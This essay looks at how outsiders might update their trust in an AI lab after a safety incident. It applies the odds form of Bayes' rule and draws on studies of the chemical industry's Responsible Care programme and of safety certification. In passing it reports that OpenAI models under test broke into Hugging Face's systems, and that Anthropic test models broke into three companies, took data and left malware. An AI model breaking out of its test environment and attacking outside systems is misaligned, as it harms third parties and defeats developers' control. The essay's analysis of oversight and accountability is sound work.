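# How outsiders should update on an AI lab's trustworthiness after a safety incident

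## What outsiders are judging, and how evidence should move them

A handful of companies, known as frontier AI labs, develop the most capable AI systems. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. These labs do some of their riskiest work before the public sees a product, when they train new models and test what the models can do with some safeguards switched off. When something goes wrong at that stage, the lab's staff hold the records, and outsiders learn about it mostly from the lab. Outsiders then have to decide how far the incident, and the lab's account of it, should change their opinion of the lab.

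A safety incident is an event in which a lab's model or safeguards caused harm, or came close to it, contrary to what the lab intended. Other definitions differ. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that classifies an event as an "AI hazard" if it could plausibly lead to harm and as an "AI incident" only if harm has occurred. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) separates safety incidents, which an AI system causes, from security incidents, in which outside attackers compromise the system, but notes that the two can be related.

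The legal definitions are narrower still. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to report "critical safety incidents", and all three define the term identically. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the incident under these laws.

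### What outsiders can see

OpenAI reported the incident on 21 July. Shortly afterwards, the software developer Simon Willison identified three documents that outsiders could use to work out what had happened: a paper describing the test, Hugging Face's notice of the break-in and OpenAI's statement. According to Arnold and Llerena, outsiders still didn't know how hard the test environment had been to escape, what instructions the models had received, how long OpenAI had taken to notice, or whether earlier episodes should have warned it. Outsiders needed those details to judge whether the incident reflected bad luck or bad practice.

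Freedman and Hadfield (2026) put the difficulty more strongly in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, writing that the public knows of the summer's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. That is an overstatement in OpenAI's case, since Hugging Face had gone public five days earlier, though without knowing whose model was responsible. The claim is true of Anthropic, which found its own cases by going back through old records. Specialists are not much better placed than the general public. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes a "massive information asymmetry" between the labs and outside scientists, and finds the labs' safety claims too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra had better access than most, having worked on an outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

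The outsiders are a mixed group. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) names users, policymakers, investors and insurers as people who need reliable ways to check that promised safeguards exist. Journalists and prospective employees belong on the list too, and each group has its own decision to make:

- Officials must decide how much to leave to a lab's word and how much to compel. Two days after OpenAI's statement, members of the US Congress introduced one bill that would give federal officials emergency powers over some AI systems and another that would require independent audits.
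- Customers must decide which of their data and systems a lab's models may touch.
- Journalists must decide which of a lab's statements to print as fact. A week passed before OpenAI named the software its models had exploited to reach the internet, a detail that, according to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face's own post had not included.
- Funders must decide whether to put money in, and on what terms. In mid-September Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reported that Anthropic was about to seek $100 billion from investors at a valuation of $2 trillion, while its leaders warned that the technology might destroy humanity.
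- Prospective staff must decide whether to give a lab some years of their working lives, and whether anyone there would listen if they objected to something.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Public debate tends to reduce all of these decisions to one question, whether people trust AI companies. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026), a poll of 13 November, consists of a single question of this kind. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reports that surveys on both sides of the Atlantic show distrust of AI and of the executives promoting it.

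The British philosopher Onora O'Neill explained why poll findings about trust are a poor guide in a June 2013 talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*. If a pollster asks whether you trust fishmongers or primary school teachers, the sensible reply is "To do what?" You may trust a particular teacher to teach a class to read and still not want her to drive the school minibus. More trust is also not good in itself, since the people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted him too much. O'Neill proposes aiming for "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust", which requires judging the other party. Trust is an attitude that outsiders hold towards a lab, while trustworthiness is how far the lab will in fact act safely and truthfully, whatever anyone believes about it.

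Of the two, trustworthiness is much harder to measure. O'Neill had explained why four years earlier in *What makes a Good Auditor?*. The untrustworthy have to hide their untrustworthiness, because a false claim that everyone can detect fails at once. A careless lab will therefore try to look careful, and much of what it publishes will resemble what a careful lab publishes. Other people's opinions do not solve this problem. O'Neill gave the example of an advertiser's claim that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong, and answered that they certainly can.

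### Commitment, competence and candour

In her talk, O'Neill named competence, honesty and reliability as the things to look for in a person. She had also included motivation in her earlier lecture. A slightly different division is more useful for an AI lab.

*Safety commitment* is a lab's willingness to make sacrifices for safety when nobody forces it to. *Safety competence* is its ability to prevent, detect and contain harm, whatever its intentions. *Candour* is its readiness to report facts that count against it, fully and early. A lab that says nothing false but volunteers nothing is honest without being candid. Reliability, the remaining item in O'Neill's list, means keeping up all three over time.

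One incident can push these estimates in opposite directions. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months before. A contractor's mistake had given the models under test a live internet connection. Freedman and Hadfield recount that the models took data during one break-in and left malware behind in another. Anthropic could have avoided embarrassment by leaving the old records alone, so the search and the announcement are evidence of candour, but its failure to notice the break-ins when they happened is evidence of weak competence. The evidence of candour is somewhat weaker because another lab's trouble had already drawn attention to failures of this kind, which made silence riskier. OpenAI's conduct was similarly mixed. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) disclosed that one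 of the company's teams had seen warning signs in late May that the leaders handling a related security problem in July did not know about.

An outsider who kept a single score for "trust in Anthropic" might let the good news cancel the bad and miss two changes, each of which matters to somebody. A hospital deciding whether to connect a model to its records cares most about competence, a legislator deciding whether voluntary reporting is enough cares most about candour, and someone weighing a job offer may care most about commitment.

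The components also depend on one another. Buie-Moltz observes in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* that organisations cannot disclose behaviour they never detect. A lab with poor monitoring may therefore stay silent in good faith. In the same article, Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia, warns that the worst case is companies hiding vulnerabilities for fear that a report will automatically bring punishment. Arnold and Llerena add that under voluntary reporting, the labs that disclose most attract the most scrutiny. Estimating the components separately removes part of this problem, because an outsider can think less of a lab's competence after a disclosure and still give it credit for disclosing.

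### The odds form of Bayes' rule

How far should each estimate move? Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the answer in a form that needs only multiplication:

**new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds are the odds an outsider gives to a claim, such as that a lab is committed to safety, before seeing the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the lab is committed than if it is not. Treating commitment as a yes-or-no matter is a simplification, since it comes in degrees. The same arithmetic works for competence and candour, with a separate ratio for each.

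Suppose an outsider starts at even odds, 1 to 1, that a lab is committed, and the lab then does something that committed labs do three times as often as uncommitted ones. The odds triple to 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75%. Counting imaginary labs gives the same result. If 60 of 100 committed labs and 20 of 100 uncommitted labs would act this way, then 60 of the 80 labs that do so are committed, which is 75%.

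The starting point matters a good deal, as a few other cases show.

| Probability before | After a ratio of 1/3 | After a ratio of 1 | After a ratio of 3 | After a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 10% | 25% | 53% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 91% |
| 90% | 75% | 90% | 96% | 99% |

A sceptic who gives a lab a 10% chance of being trustworthy and an admirer who gives it 90% can agree on how strong the evidence from an incident is, update correctly and still be far apart. Their remaining disagreement comes from their prior odds, so going over the incident again will not settle it.

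The column for a ratio of 1 needs the most attention in practice. Evidence has a ratio of 1 when committed and uncommitted labs would produce it equally often, and it should not change an outsider's view, however impressive it looks. After a serious incident, nearly every lab will say that it takes safety seriously. If 99% of committed labs and 95% of uncommitted ones would say so, the ratio is 99/95, or about 1.04, and the statement should barely change an outsider's view. Silence would be stronger evidence, because only 1% of committed labs would stay silent, compared with 5% of uncommitted ones, which is a ratio of 1 to 5 against the lab.

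Labs choose much of what outsiders see, so outsiders also have to account for the choice to publish. In a hypothetical example, every lab has a 50% chance of an incident in a given year, candid labs report 80% of their incidents, and other labs report 30%. A candid lab then has a 40% chance of reporting an incident that year, compared with 15% for another lab, a ratio of about 2.7 in favour of candour. The chance of no report is 60% for a candid lab and 85% for another lab, a ratio of about 0.7. In this example, a lab that reports an incident looks more candid than one that reports none. The example leaves out competence, and if candid labs also had fewer incidents, a report would be weaker evidence of candour.

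Nobody has measured such ratios for AI labs, so outsiders have to estimate them, and two reasonable people may differ by a factor of two or more. The rule is still useful because applying it requires asking how often a lab that did not care about safety would have done the same thing, which is easy to overlook. O'Neill cautions in her lecture that individual examples of good or bad conduct "could not, in principle, demonstrate" whether someone is generally trustworthy. The rule allows for this, because an incident can shift the odds that a lab is trustworthy without settling the question.

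### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make just as easily whether it is true or false. A lab's assurance that safety is its first priority is the clearest example. Its likelihood ratio is close to 1 because a lab that isn't committed to safety can give the same assurance just as easily.

A costly signal is an act that a lab without real commitment would find too expensive to imitate. O'Neill's talk gives an example, though she does not use the term. She trusts the shop where she buys her socks because it makes itself vulnerable to her by taking them back without asking questions. A shop that sold bad socks could not afford to make that offer. The act must also cost a careless lab more than a careful one, or a careless lab with plenty of money will perform it too.

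Many statements by labs are hard to weigh as evidence. When AI executives warned in September 2026 that their own systems could endanger humanity, ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) asked what they had to gain. Olson quotes the investor Gavin Baker, who thought that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was surely sincere in proposing new regulation, but also that the proposals would be good for his business in the long term. If Baker is right, the proposals are sincere but still weak evidence of commitment, because a purely commercial lab in Anthropic's position might have made them too. The evidence would be stronger if the lab went on to accept a rule that cost it money or delayed a product.

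### The order of the steps

It helps to take the evidence in roughly the order it arises, and to settle the starting estimate before reading about the incident, so that the incident does not influence it. That estimate can draw on other industries whose firms promised to police themselves, where researchers have compared the promises with the results. The lab's own earlier promises come next, both in its published safety policies and in its leaders' less formal statements. The incident follows, considered as far as possible apart from anybody's explanation of it, and then the lab's account. An outside investigation, if there is one, may confirm that account, correct it or fill its gaps. The lab's conduct over the following months shows whether it kept its new promises once attention had moved elsewhere. The last step is to combine the ratios, counting each fact only once even if it appears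 in two documents.

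## The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme: did joining predict safety?

AI labs' history is a poor source for a starting estimate. Only a handful of frontier labs exist, their safety policies are a few years old, and nobody outside them keeps a uniform count of their failures. An outsider who started from that history would also tend to count the same evidence twice, first in the starting estimate and again at a later step. Some other industries have decades of data on self-regulation.

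Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's self-regulation programme, is among the most closely studied of these efforts. In such a programme, an industry's firms adopt safety or environmental rules that no law requires. Researchers can judge Responsible Care by records that the industry did not design. Since 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected yearly figures on toxic emissions from individual plants, and the reporting requirement applies to members and non-members alike. Many chemical firms also stayed out of the programme, so researchers can compare them with members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that in other concentrated industries nearly every firm tends to join at about the same time. This makes a programme's effect hard to identify.

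### What members promised after Bhopal

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputations of other chemical companies as well. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that the share of the public with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls showed that people did not distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. A careful firm could therefore suffer for a careless firm's accident, and the large companies realised they could do little about this alone.

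Their trade association, then the Chemical Manufacturers Association and now the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care. Members ratified the programme in October 1989, and the association made participation a condition of membership. Firms agreed to follow ten guiding principles, including giving safety priority when planning new products and promptly telling officials and the public about hazards. They also accepted six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution, customers' handling of products, and relations with neighbouring communities.

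The codes required firms to carry out certain activities but didn't set the results they had to achieve. Under the pollution code, for example, a firm had to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but it chose its own target. King and Lenox note that a firm could have complied by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

Nobody outside the industry checked whether firms followed the programme. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association's policy was to expel firms that persistently ignored the programme, but at the time of King and Lenox's study it had never expelled one for that reason. A member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limits how far competitors may punish one another.

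In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organisation, telephoned 192 plants belonging to members and asked nine questions about their safety and environmental policies, which the programme obliged them to make public. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) report in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* that 58% of the plants responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. In *Policing Pollution*, Gunningham (1994) identified collective action problems in the Australian programme, where each firm could benefit from the shared reputation while leaving the expense to others.

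Scholars disagreed about whether such a programme could work. Many economists expected it to fail in two ways. Bad firms would join to disguise their records if the association could not keep them out, and members would adopt the rules on paper but skip the costly part if the association could not detect or punish this. Other scholars thought penalties mattered less, because executives might shame colleagues whose firms lagged behind, attitudes inside firms might change, and better firms might teach others cheaper ways to cut waste.

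### Who joined, and how fast they improved

King and Lenox tested these ideas using data from 1987 to 1996 on about 1,500 chemical firms, which owned 3,606 plants. Of these firms, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members tended to be large, so they owned about a third of the plants.

The EPA's list of toxic chemicals runs from methanol to phosgene, a chemical weapon, so adding up pounds of emissions would have meant little. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by their toxicity, using the quantities at which US law requires emergency action after a spill. That quantity is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. Each plant's yearly total was

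**weighted emissions = sum over all chemicals of (pounds released ÷ reportable quantity)**

so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.

Big plants emit more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others, however well the owner runs the plant. For each branch of the industry in each year, King and Lenox therefore estimated what a plant with a given number of employees would normally emit. They then scored each plant by the difference:

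**relative emissions = actual weighted emissions − expected weighted emissions**

A positive score meant that a plant was dirtier than others of its size and type. The scores were put on a common scale and then averaged across each firm's plants, with larger plants given more weight.

The firms that belonged in 1990 were larger than the rest, more dependent on chemicals and better known. The researchers measured fame by asking business students which companies and brands they recognised. Members also worked in dirtier branches of the industry and emitted more than similar firms in the same branch. This is a selection effect, a difference between members and non-members that existed before the members joined.

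King and Lenox had predicted that dirtier firms would be more likely to join, because they have more to learn from competitors and more use for the protection that membership offers. After an accident, a member could point to the programme as proof that it had followed accepted practice. They compare this protection to insurance, and add that it works only while outsiders can't easily see how individual members perform.

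From 1990 to 1996, members also improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference of 0.045 points a year was statistically significant but small, since the standard deviation of yearly changes was about 0.4. In a separate comparison of total weighted emissions before and after the programme began, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by about 2.

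Somebody who watched only the members would have missed this, because the whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period and members had real progress to report. In Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's data, the raw averages even favour members, whose air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year, against 2.6% for non-members. But members started from a higher level, and King and Lenox found that dirty firms generally improve faster than clean ones, partly because they have cheap improvements left to make. A fair comparison is therefore with non-members that started out equally dirty.

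The evidence that members improved more slowly is weaker than the evidence that dirtier firms joined. King and Lenox repeated the analysis with fixed effects, a method that compares each firm with itself over time and so removes any constant difference between firms. The difference in improvement between members and non-members was then no longer statistically significant, but that estimate relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox concluded that they could not be sure the programme had slowed members' improvement, but could be more confident that it had not sped it up.

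They also raised a possible problem with their data. Plants report their own emissions to the EPA, and members may have reported more carefully than other firms. If so, their candor would have made them look dirtier than they were.

Even if the programme did little to reduce pollution, it may have achieved its founders' main aim of protecting the industry's reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that the harm one firm's accident caused to other chemical firms rose after the industry's crisis and fell after the programme began. King and Lenox describe the industry's reputation as a kind of common property. Fishermen who overfish lose their fish, but a trade association can protect a shared reputation by changing public opinion without reducing pollution.

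### Correcting for the selection effect

If dirty firms choose to join, simply comparing members with non-members can't show what the programme did to them. Firms that find it hard to cut pollution may join to get help, which makes the programme look less effective than it is. But firms that were going to clean up anyway may also join, because the rules will cost them nothing extra, and this makes the programme look more effective than it is.

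The ideal solution would be to assign firms to the programme by lottery. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger instead used what economists call an instrument, something that makes a firm more likely to join but doesn't otherwise affect pollution at the plant under study. Suppose, to use their example, that local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care now costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If it joins, its Louisiana plant also enters the programme, for a reason unconnected with that plant's own pollution. Using many such cases, the researchers could compare members' plants with what they call "statistically equivalent" plants outside the programme.

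They used a second kind of instrument, based on earlier membership in the trade association. Some firms had joined for its lobbying and publicity work before Responsible Care existed, and the programme later became a condition of a membership they already wanted.

Both instruments rest on assumptions. The Dow example fails if engineers in New Jersey share what they learned with colleagues in Louisiana, because the New Jersey clean-up would then affect Louisiana's pollution directly. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical tests and found no sign that the instruments were invalid, though they acknowledge that no test can prove an instrument valid.

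The 2013 version of the study covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the estimated increase offset more than three years of that decline.

People sometimes quote 7 to 9% as the study's result, but this lower figure comes from an earlier draft, which used a smaller sample of 2,735 plants. It refers to air pollution per employee and appears in only a few versions of the analysis, including one that let the programme's effect differ between periods. The draft's main estimate was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval running from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. The published study also found a 15.1% rise in pollution intensity, which adjusts for a plant's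 scale, so much of the gap between draft and publication must come from changes in the sample and method rather than the choice of measure.

The estimate changes too much between versions to be quoted to the decimal point. But neither version shows an overall reduction, and the most favourable end of the draft's range is a cut of only 2%. The draft also includes a search for groups of plants that the programme might have helped, which found significant reductions at about 1% of members' plants.

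### Why accidents seemed to tell a different story

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found almost the opposite for accidents. In their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69%. The published version, also from 2013, gives the same figures. The study covers 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms, again from 1988 to 2001, and counts accidents that killed at least one person or put three or more in hospital. For accidents that involved process safety or breaches of rules related to the programme's codes, the estimated fall was about 86%.

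The authors argue that the results differed because preventing accidents costs firms less than cutting pollution. A company can prevent many accidents by getting its senior managers to focus on safety, and workers will cooperate because their lives are at stake. Fewer accidents also mean lower insurance premiums and fewer lawsuits. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and many of the chemicals on the EPA's list were not subject to limits, so a firm gained little by emitting less. Responsible Care required chief executives to sign safety reports and face their peers at regional meetings, and plants to audit themselves. These measures could plausibly direct managers' attention to safety without persuading them to pay for a new production line.

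This account is plausible, but the accident result is much weaker than the 69% figure suggests, for several reasons.

The estimate is based on 304 accidents in 23,780 plant-years (a plant-year is one plant observed for one year), whereas every plant in the pollution studies supplied an emissions figure each year. The estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level, which is looser than the usual standard, and the estimated effect on fatal accidents is not significant even at that level.

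Some of the underlying numbers are also hard to believe. According to the model, members' plants without the programme would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year in total, but 6.70 related to process safety or the codes. The second group is part of the first, so it cannot be larger.

The authors also used propensity score matching, which pairs each member's plant with a non-member's plant that looked equally likely to join. The estimated reduction was much smaller, at 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. Members' plants had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, so this estimate implies that membership cut accidents by roughly 30%. The authors preferred their instrumental variable method because matching corrects only for differences that appear in the data.

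Later evidence weakens the case for the instrument, which was the share of a firm's toxic emissions that came from chemicals classed as hazardous air pollutants. Federal law already required firms to control these chemicals, so a firm with a high share could follow the programme's pollution code cheaply and was expected to be more likely to join. In the original data, high-share firms were more likely to be members. *The Effects of Third Party Certification on Voluntary Self-Regulation of Accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2017) applied the same kind of model to later years in an appendix and found that high-share firms were less likely to belong in 1995 to 2004. It also found no significant fall in accidents in those years, and only weak evidence of one in 2005 to 2010.

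Li and colleagues (2014) suggest that the programme may have worked early on, when the memory of Bhopal was fresh, and that other firms then caught up. In 1992, US regulators introduced a process safety standard that applied to members and non-members alike. An early benefit that later faded could explain both sets of results, but so could an original estimate that was too high. It is reasonable to think that Responsible Care prevented some accidents in its first years, but the estimate that it cut them by two thirds is too uncertain to rely on.

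### Did outside certification help?

By the late 1990s the industry knew that its honour system was not convincing people. In 1996 the association introduced reviews by industry peers, which looked at a company's management processes but did not check whether it obeyed regulations. In 1998 the Public Interest Research Group repeated its telephone test and found that only a quarter of plants were willing and able to share the information the programme required.

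In June 2002, the association approved the idea of third-party certification, in which an outside body checks that a firm meets a programme's rules. When Michael Lenox's findings made news that autumn, Terry Yosie, the vice president of Responsible Care, said in the Duke Chronicle article *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the programme was taking the criticism seriously and had already changed significantly. Certification became mandatory from 2005, and every member had to complete a first round by the end of 2007 and renew it every three years.

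This change gave researchers a natural test, because they could measure how much members' records changed after 2005 and subtract the change at other chemical plants over the same years. This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that affected the whole industry, such as a recession or a new law.

Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no significant effect on how often accidents happened or how severe they were. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) reports no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants over the same period. An early draft of that research had found a decline in emissions, which Li and colleagues cited in 2014 as a sign that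 certification could help where a programme was failing, but the published result no longer supports that claim.

A null result on accidents is weaker evidence than one on emissions, because serious accidents are rare. In the larger sample that Li and colleagues used in 2014, members' plants had only 55 accidents in 16 years, or 0.81 per 100 plants a year. The margin of error around their estimate included a fall of about half, so certification could have prevented many accidents without the researchers being able to tell.

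Certification has a better record in some other settings, so its failure here may also reflect how little the programme required. Auditors checked management systems, and a firm can have an orderly system for pursuing an undemanding target. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, reports that 87% of Responsible Care went beyond legal requirements in 1988 but only 25% did by 2002. Confirming that a firm follows rules that are mostly law already will not change its behaviour much.

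### What membership told an observer

The corrections for selection are all meant to show whether the programme changed the firms that joined, which legislators need to know when they consider encouraging such programmes. An outsider setting a starting estimate needs to know whether membership predicts a firm's safety. These questions can have different answers. Hospital treatment may make patients healthier, for example, but a person in hospital is still more likely to be ill than a person in the street.

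An outsider using membership to predict a firm's safety should compare members with non-members without correcting for selection, because which firms chose to join is useful information. The result looks quite different from the estimates of what the programme caused.

| Outcome | Members compared with non-members | Estimated effect of joining |
|---|---|---|
| Air pollution per employee, 1990–2001 (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, draft) | About 20% higher, allowing for size, business and past pollution | 3–5% higher, not significant |
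| Serious accidents per 100 plants a year, 1988–2001 (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran) | 1.59 against 1.12 | 69% lower |
| Serious accidents per 100 plants a year, 1995–2010 (Li and colleagues) | 0.81 against 0.64, not significant | No significant effect |

The middle row shows the contrast best. Even if the programme prevented two thirds of the accidents that members would otherwise have had, members' plants still had about 40% more accidents than other plants. Someone choosing where to live who knew only which plants belonged to Responsible Care would have been slightly safer avoiding those plants.

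An outsider can turn this into a starting estimate with the odds form of Bayes' rule. If, for example, 40% of well-run plants and 60% of badly run ones belong to a programme, the likelihood ratio for membership is 40/60, or about 0.67. An outsider who gave a plant even odds of being well run should lower them to 2 to 3, a probability of 40%, on learning that it is a member.

Those percentages are invented, but King and Lenox's data suggest that the ratio is realistic. They report a correlation of 0.079 between membership and relative emissions, and members made up 8.6% of their observations. If emissions scores follow a bell curve, these figures imply that about 40% of members were cleaner than the typical firm and 60% were dirtier, which is a likelihood ratio of about 0.66. Although the correlation is negligible for most purposes, it lowers a 50% estimate that a firm is cleaner than the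 typical one to about 40%, when most people would have expected membership to raise it.

Staying out of the programme was much less informative. In the invented example, 60% of good plants and 40% of poor ones stay out, so staying out has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises the estimated chance that a plant is good from 50% to 60%. Among the real firms, the great majority of both kinds stayed out, so the same calculation gives only 51%.

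How much an observer can learn from membership also depends on what else they know. Members' plants were larger than other plants, and large plants have more people who could be hurt, so some of the difference in accident rates is due to size alone. An observer who knew a plant's size should compare it with others of the same size, and would learn less from its membership. One who could look up the plant's emissions would learn even less. People who know little else about a plant learn the most from its membership, and they are also the most likely to be reassured by it.

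The ratio would have been closer to 1 if nearly every firm had joined. If 90% of good firms and 95% of poor ones were in the programme, membership would lower a 50% estimate that a firm is good only to 49%. Having a safety framework, a published document on testing for severe risks, is similarly weak evidence about an AI lab if all its main competitors have one too.

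## Which kinds of self-regulation went with better safety

Responsible Care had no outside certification for its first decade and a half, then made it mandatory for every member. Some other programmes admit a firm only after an outside auditor has visited. Some expel members that break the rules, send inspectors from other firms, or operate alongside a regulator that can step in if the industry fails.

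These differences seem to matter. In *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?*, Flankova, Tashman and colleagues (2024) pooled 103 studies of 23 programmes and found that the rigour of a programme's internal rules determined whether its members' environmental performance improved. They argue that earlier research was inconclusive partly because most studies looked at one programme and so couldn't compare designs. The pooled result doesn't show which rules improve performance, though, and the individual programmes are more useful for that.

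### Programmes without checks

The US ski industry's Sustainable Slopes programme resembles early Responsible Care. The National Ski Areas Association set it up with federal and state agencies, and 177 resorts signed its charter. According to High Country News' *Ski areas green image not backed by action*, the programme had no outside oversight, specific performance standards or penalties.

*Is Greener Whiter?* (Rivera and De Leon, 2004) studied the first years of the Sustainable Slopes Program at ski areas in the western United States. Members were more likely than non-members to score poorly on an environmental scorecard that conservation groups compiled. The groups graded members and non-members in the same way, though a resort might dispute their priorities. The result is consistent with the emissions data on Responsible Care.

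*The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) offers a way to understand this pattern by sorting firms into four types. Leaders join a programme and do the work, while laggards join without doing it. Loners behave well without joining, and free riders neither join nor do the work. If nobody checks, outsiders can't tell leaders from laggards, so they learn from a firm's membership only how members behave on average. In the chemical and ski industries, members apparently behaved slightly worse on average than non-members.

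### Outside certification

Outside checks should help by making a certificate harder for firms with poor safety to get. The best evidence comes from OHSAS 18001, an international standard for managing workplace safety. The British Standards Institution published it in 1999, and ISO 45001 has since replaced it. To be certified, a firm must set up procedures for finding and controlling hazards, which an outside body then checks. Like the chemical industry's codes, the standard covers procedures but sets no limit on injuries, so there was reason to doubt that certified firms would be safer.

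Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined 1995 to 2016 records from some of the world's largest certification bodies with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, the opposite of the selection effect in Responsible Care. Using matching and difference-in-differences, the researchers estimated that certification then reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%, and reduced cases that required a job change or restricted duties by 24%.

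In *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024) found the same selection effect in Denmark but no further improvement. They compared 805 workplaces that adopted a certified safety system with 12,297 matched workplaces that did not, between 2010 and 2018. The adopters' risk of severe accidents was already 14% lower two years before certification (95% confidence interval 2% to 24%), and it was 15% lower three years after. The adopters may always have been safer, or they may have improved while preparing for the audit.

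These studies reach different conclusions about whether certification makes workplaces safer, but they all find that certified workplaces are safer on average. That correlation is enough for an outsider who only wants to predict how safe a workplace is.

Spanish data are less encouraging. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used a government survey of 5,147 firms, 1,898 of them certified.

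| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Certified firms had fewer minor and serious accidents than uncertified firms, but neither difference was statistically significant. Their rate of fatal accidents was nearly 13 times as high, which was a significant difference. Certification probably didn't cause it. The comparison doesn't adjust for the type of work, and the study also found that certification was more common in dangerous sectors. Deaths are also rare enough for a few firms to distort the average, and managers supplied the accident figures in interviews. Still, a customer who knew that a firm was certified but not what work it did could have drawn the wrong conclusion about fatal accidents.

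Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues suggest that firms in hazardous sectors seek certificates because they are under more pressure to look responsible. An outsider should therefore compare a certified firm with others that do similar work, as the American and Danish researchers did.

Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, studied 211 certified American manufacturers and found that safety improved after certification. The gains were larger in firms with complex and tightly coupled operations, where trouble in one part spreads quickly to others. An AI lab fits that description better than a simple workshop does.

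One likely reason OHSAS 18001 certificates went with better safety, while certifying Responsible Care's members made no measurable difference, is that firms could choose whether to seek OHSAS 18001. A well-run workplace can pass the audit with little extra effort, while a disorderly one has to change a good deal first, so holding the certificate is evidence of a well-run workplace. The chemical association required every member to be certified, so its certificate couldn't distinguish one member from another.

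The evidence on ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, is similar. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* examined thousands of American manufacturing plants and found that those that adopted the standard already had better environmental records, and then improved further. The paper contrasts this with the poor results of programmes that lacked independent verification.

Certification doesn't always work even where it is optional. *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of "Sustainable" Certification* reviewed 37 studies of labels for goods and services, but classified only 14 as using methods likely to give credible results. Six of those 14 found an environmental, social or economic benefit.

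### Penalties for breaking the rules

A check can keep laggards out only if failing it has consequences. Failing often has no consequences in the Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP), which the US workplace safety regulator OSHA has run since 1982.

To join the programme, a worksite needs a thorough safety system and injury rates below its industry's average. Three to five inspectors typically spend about four days there before OSHA admits it. Inspectors return every three to five years to sites in the top tier, called Star. In exchange, OSHA exempts participating sites from routine inspections, but it must ask a site to withdraw if it stops meeting the requirements.

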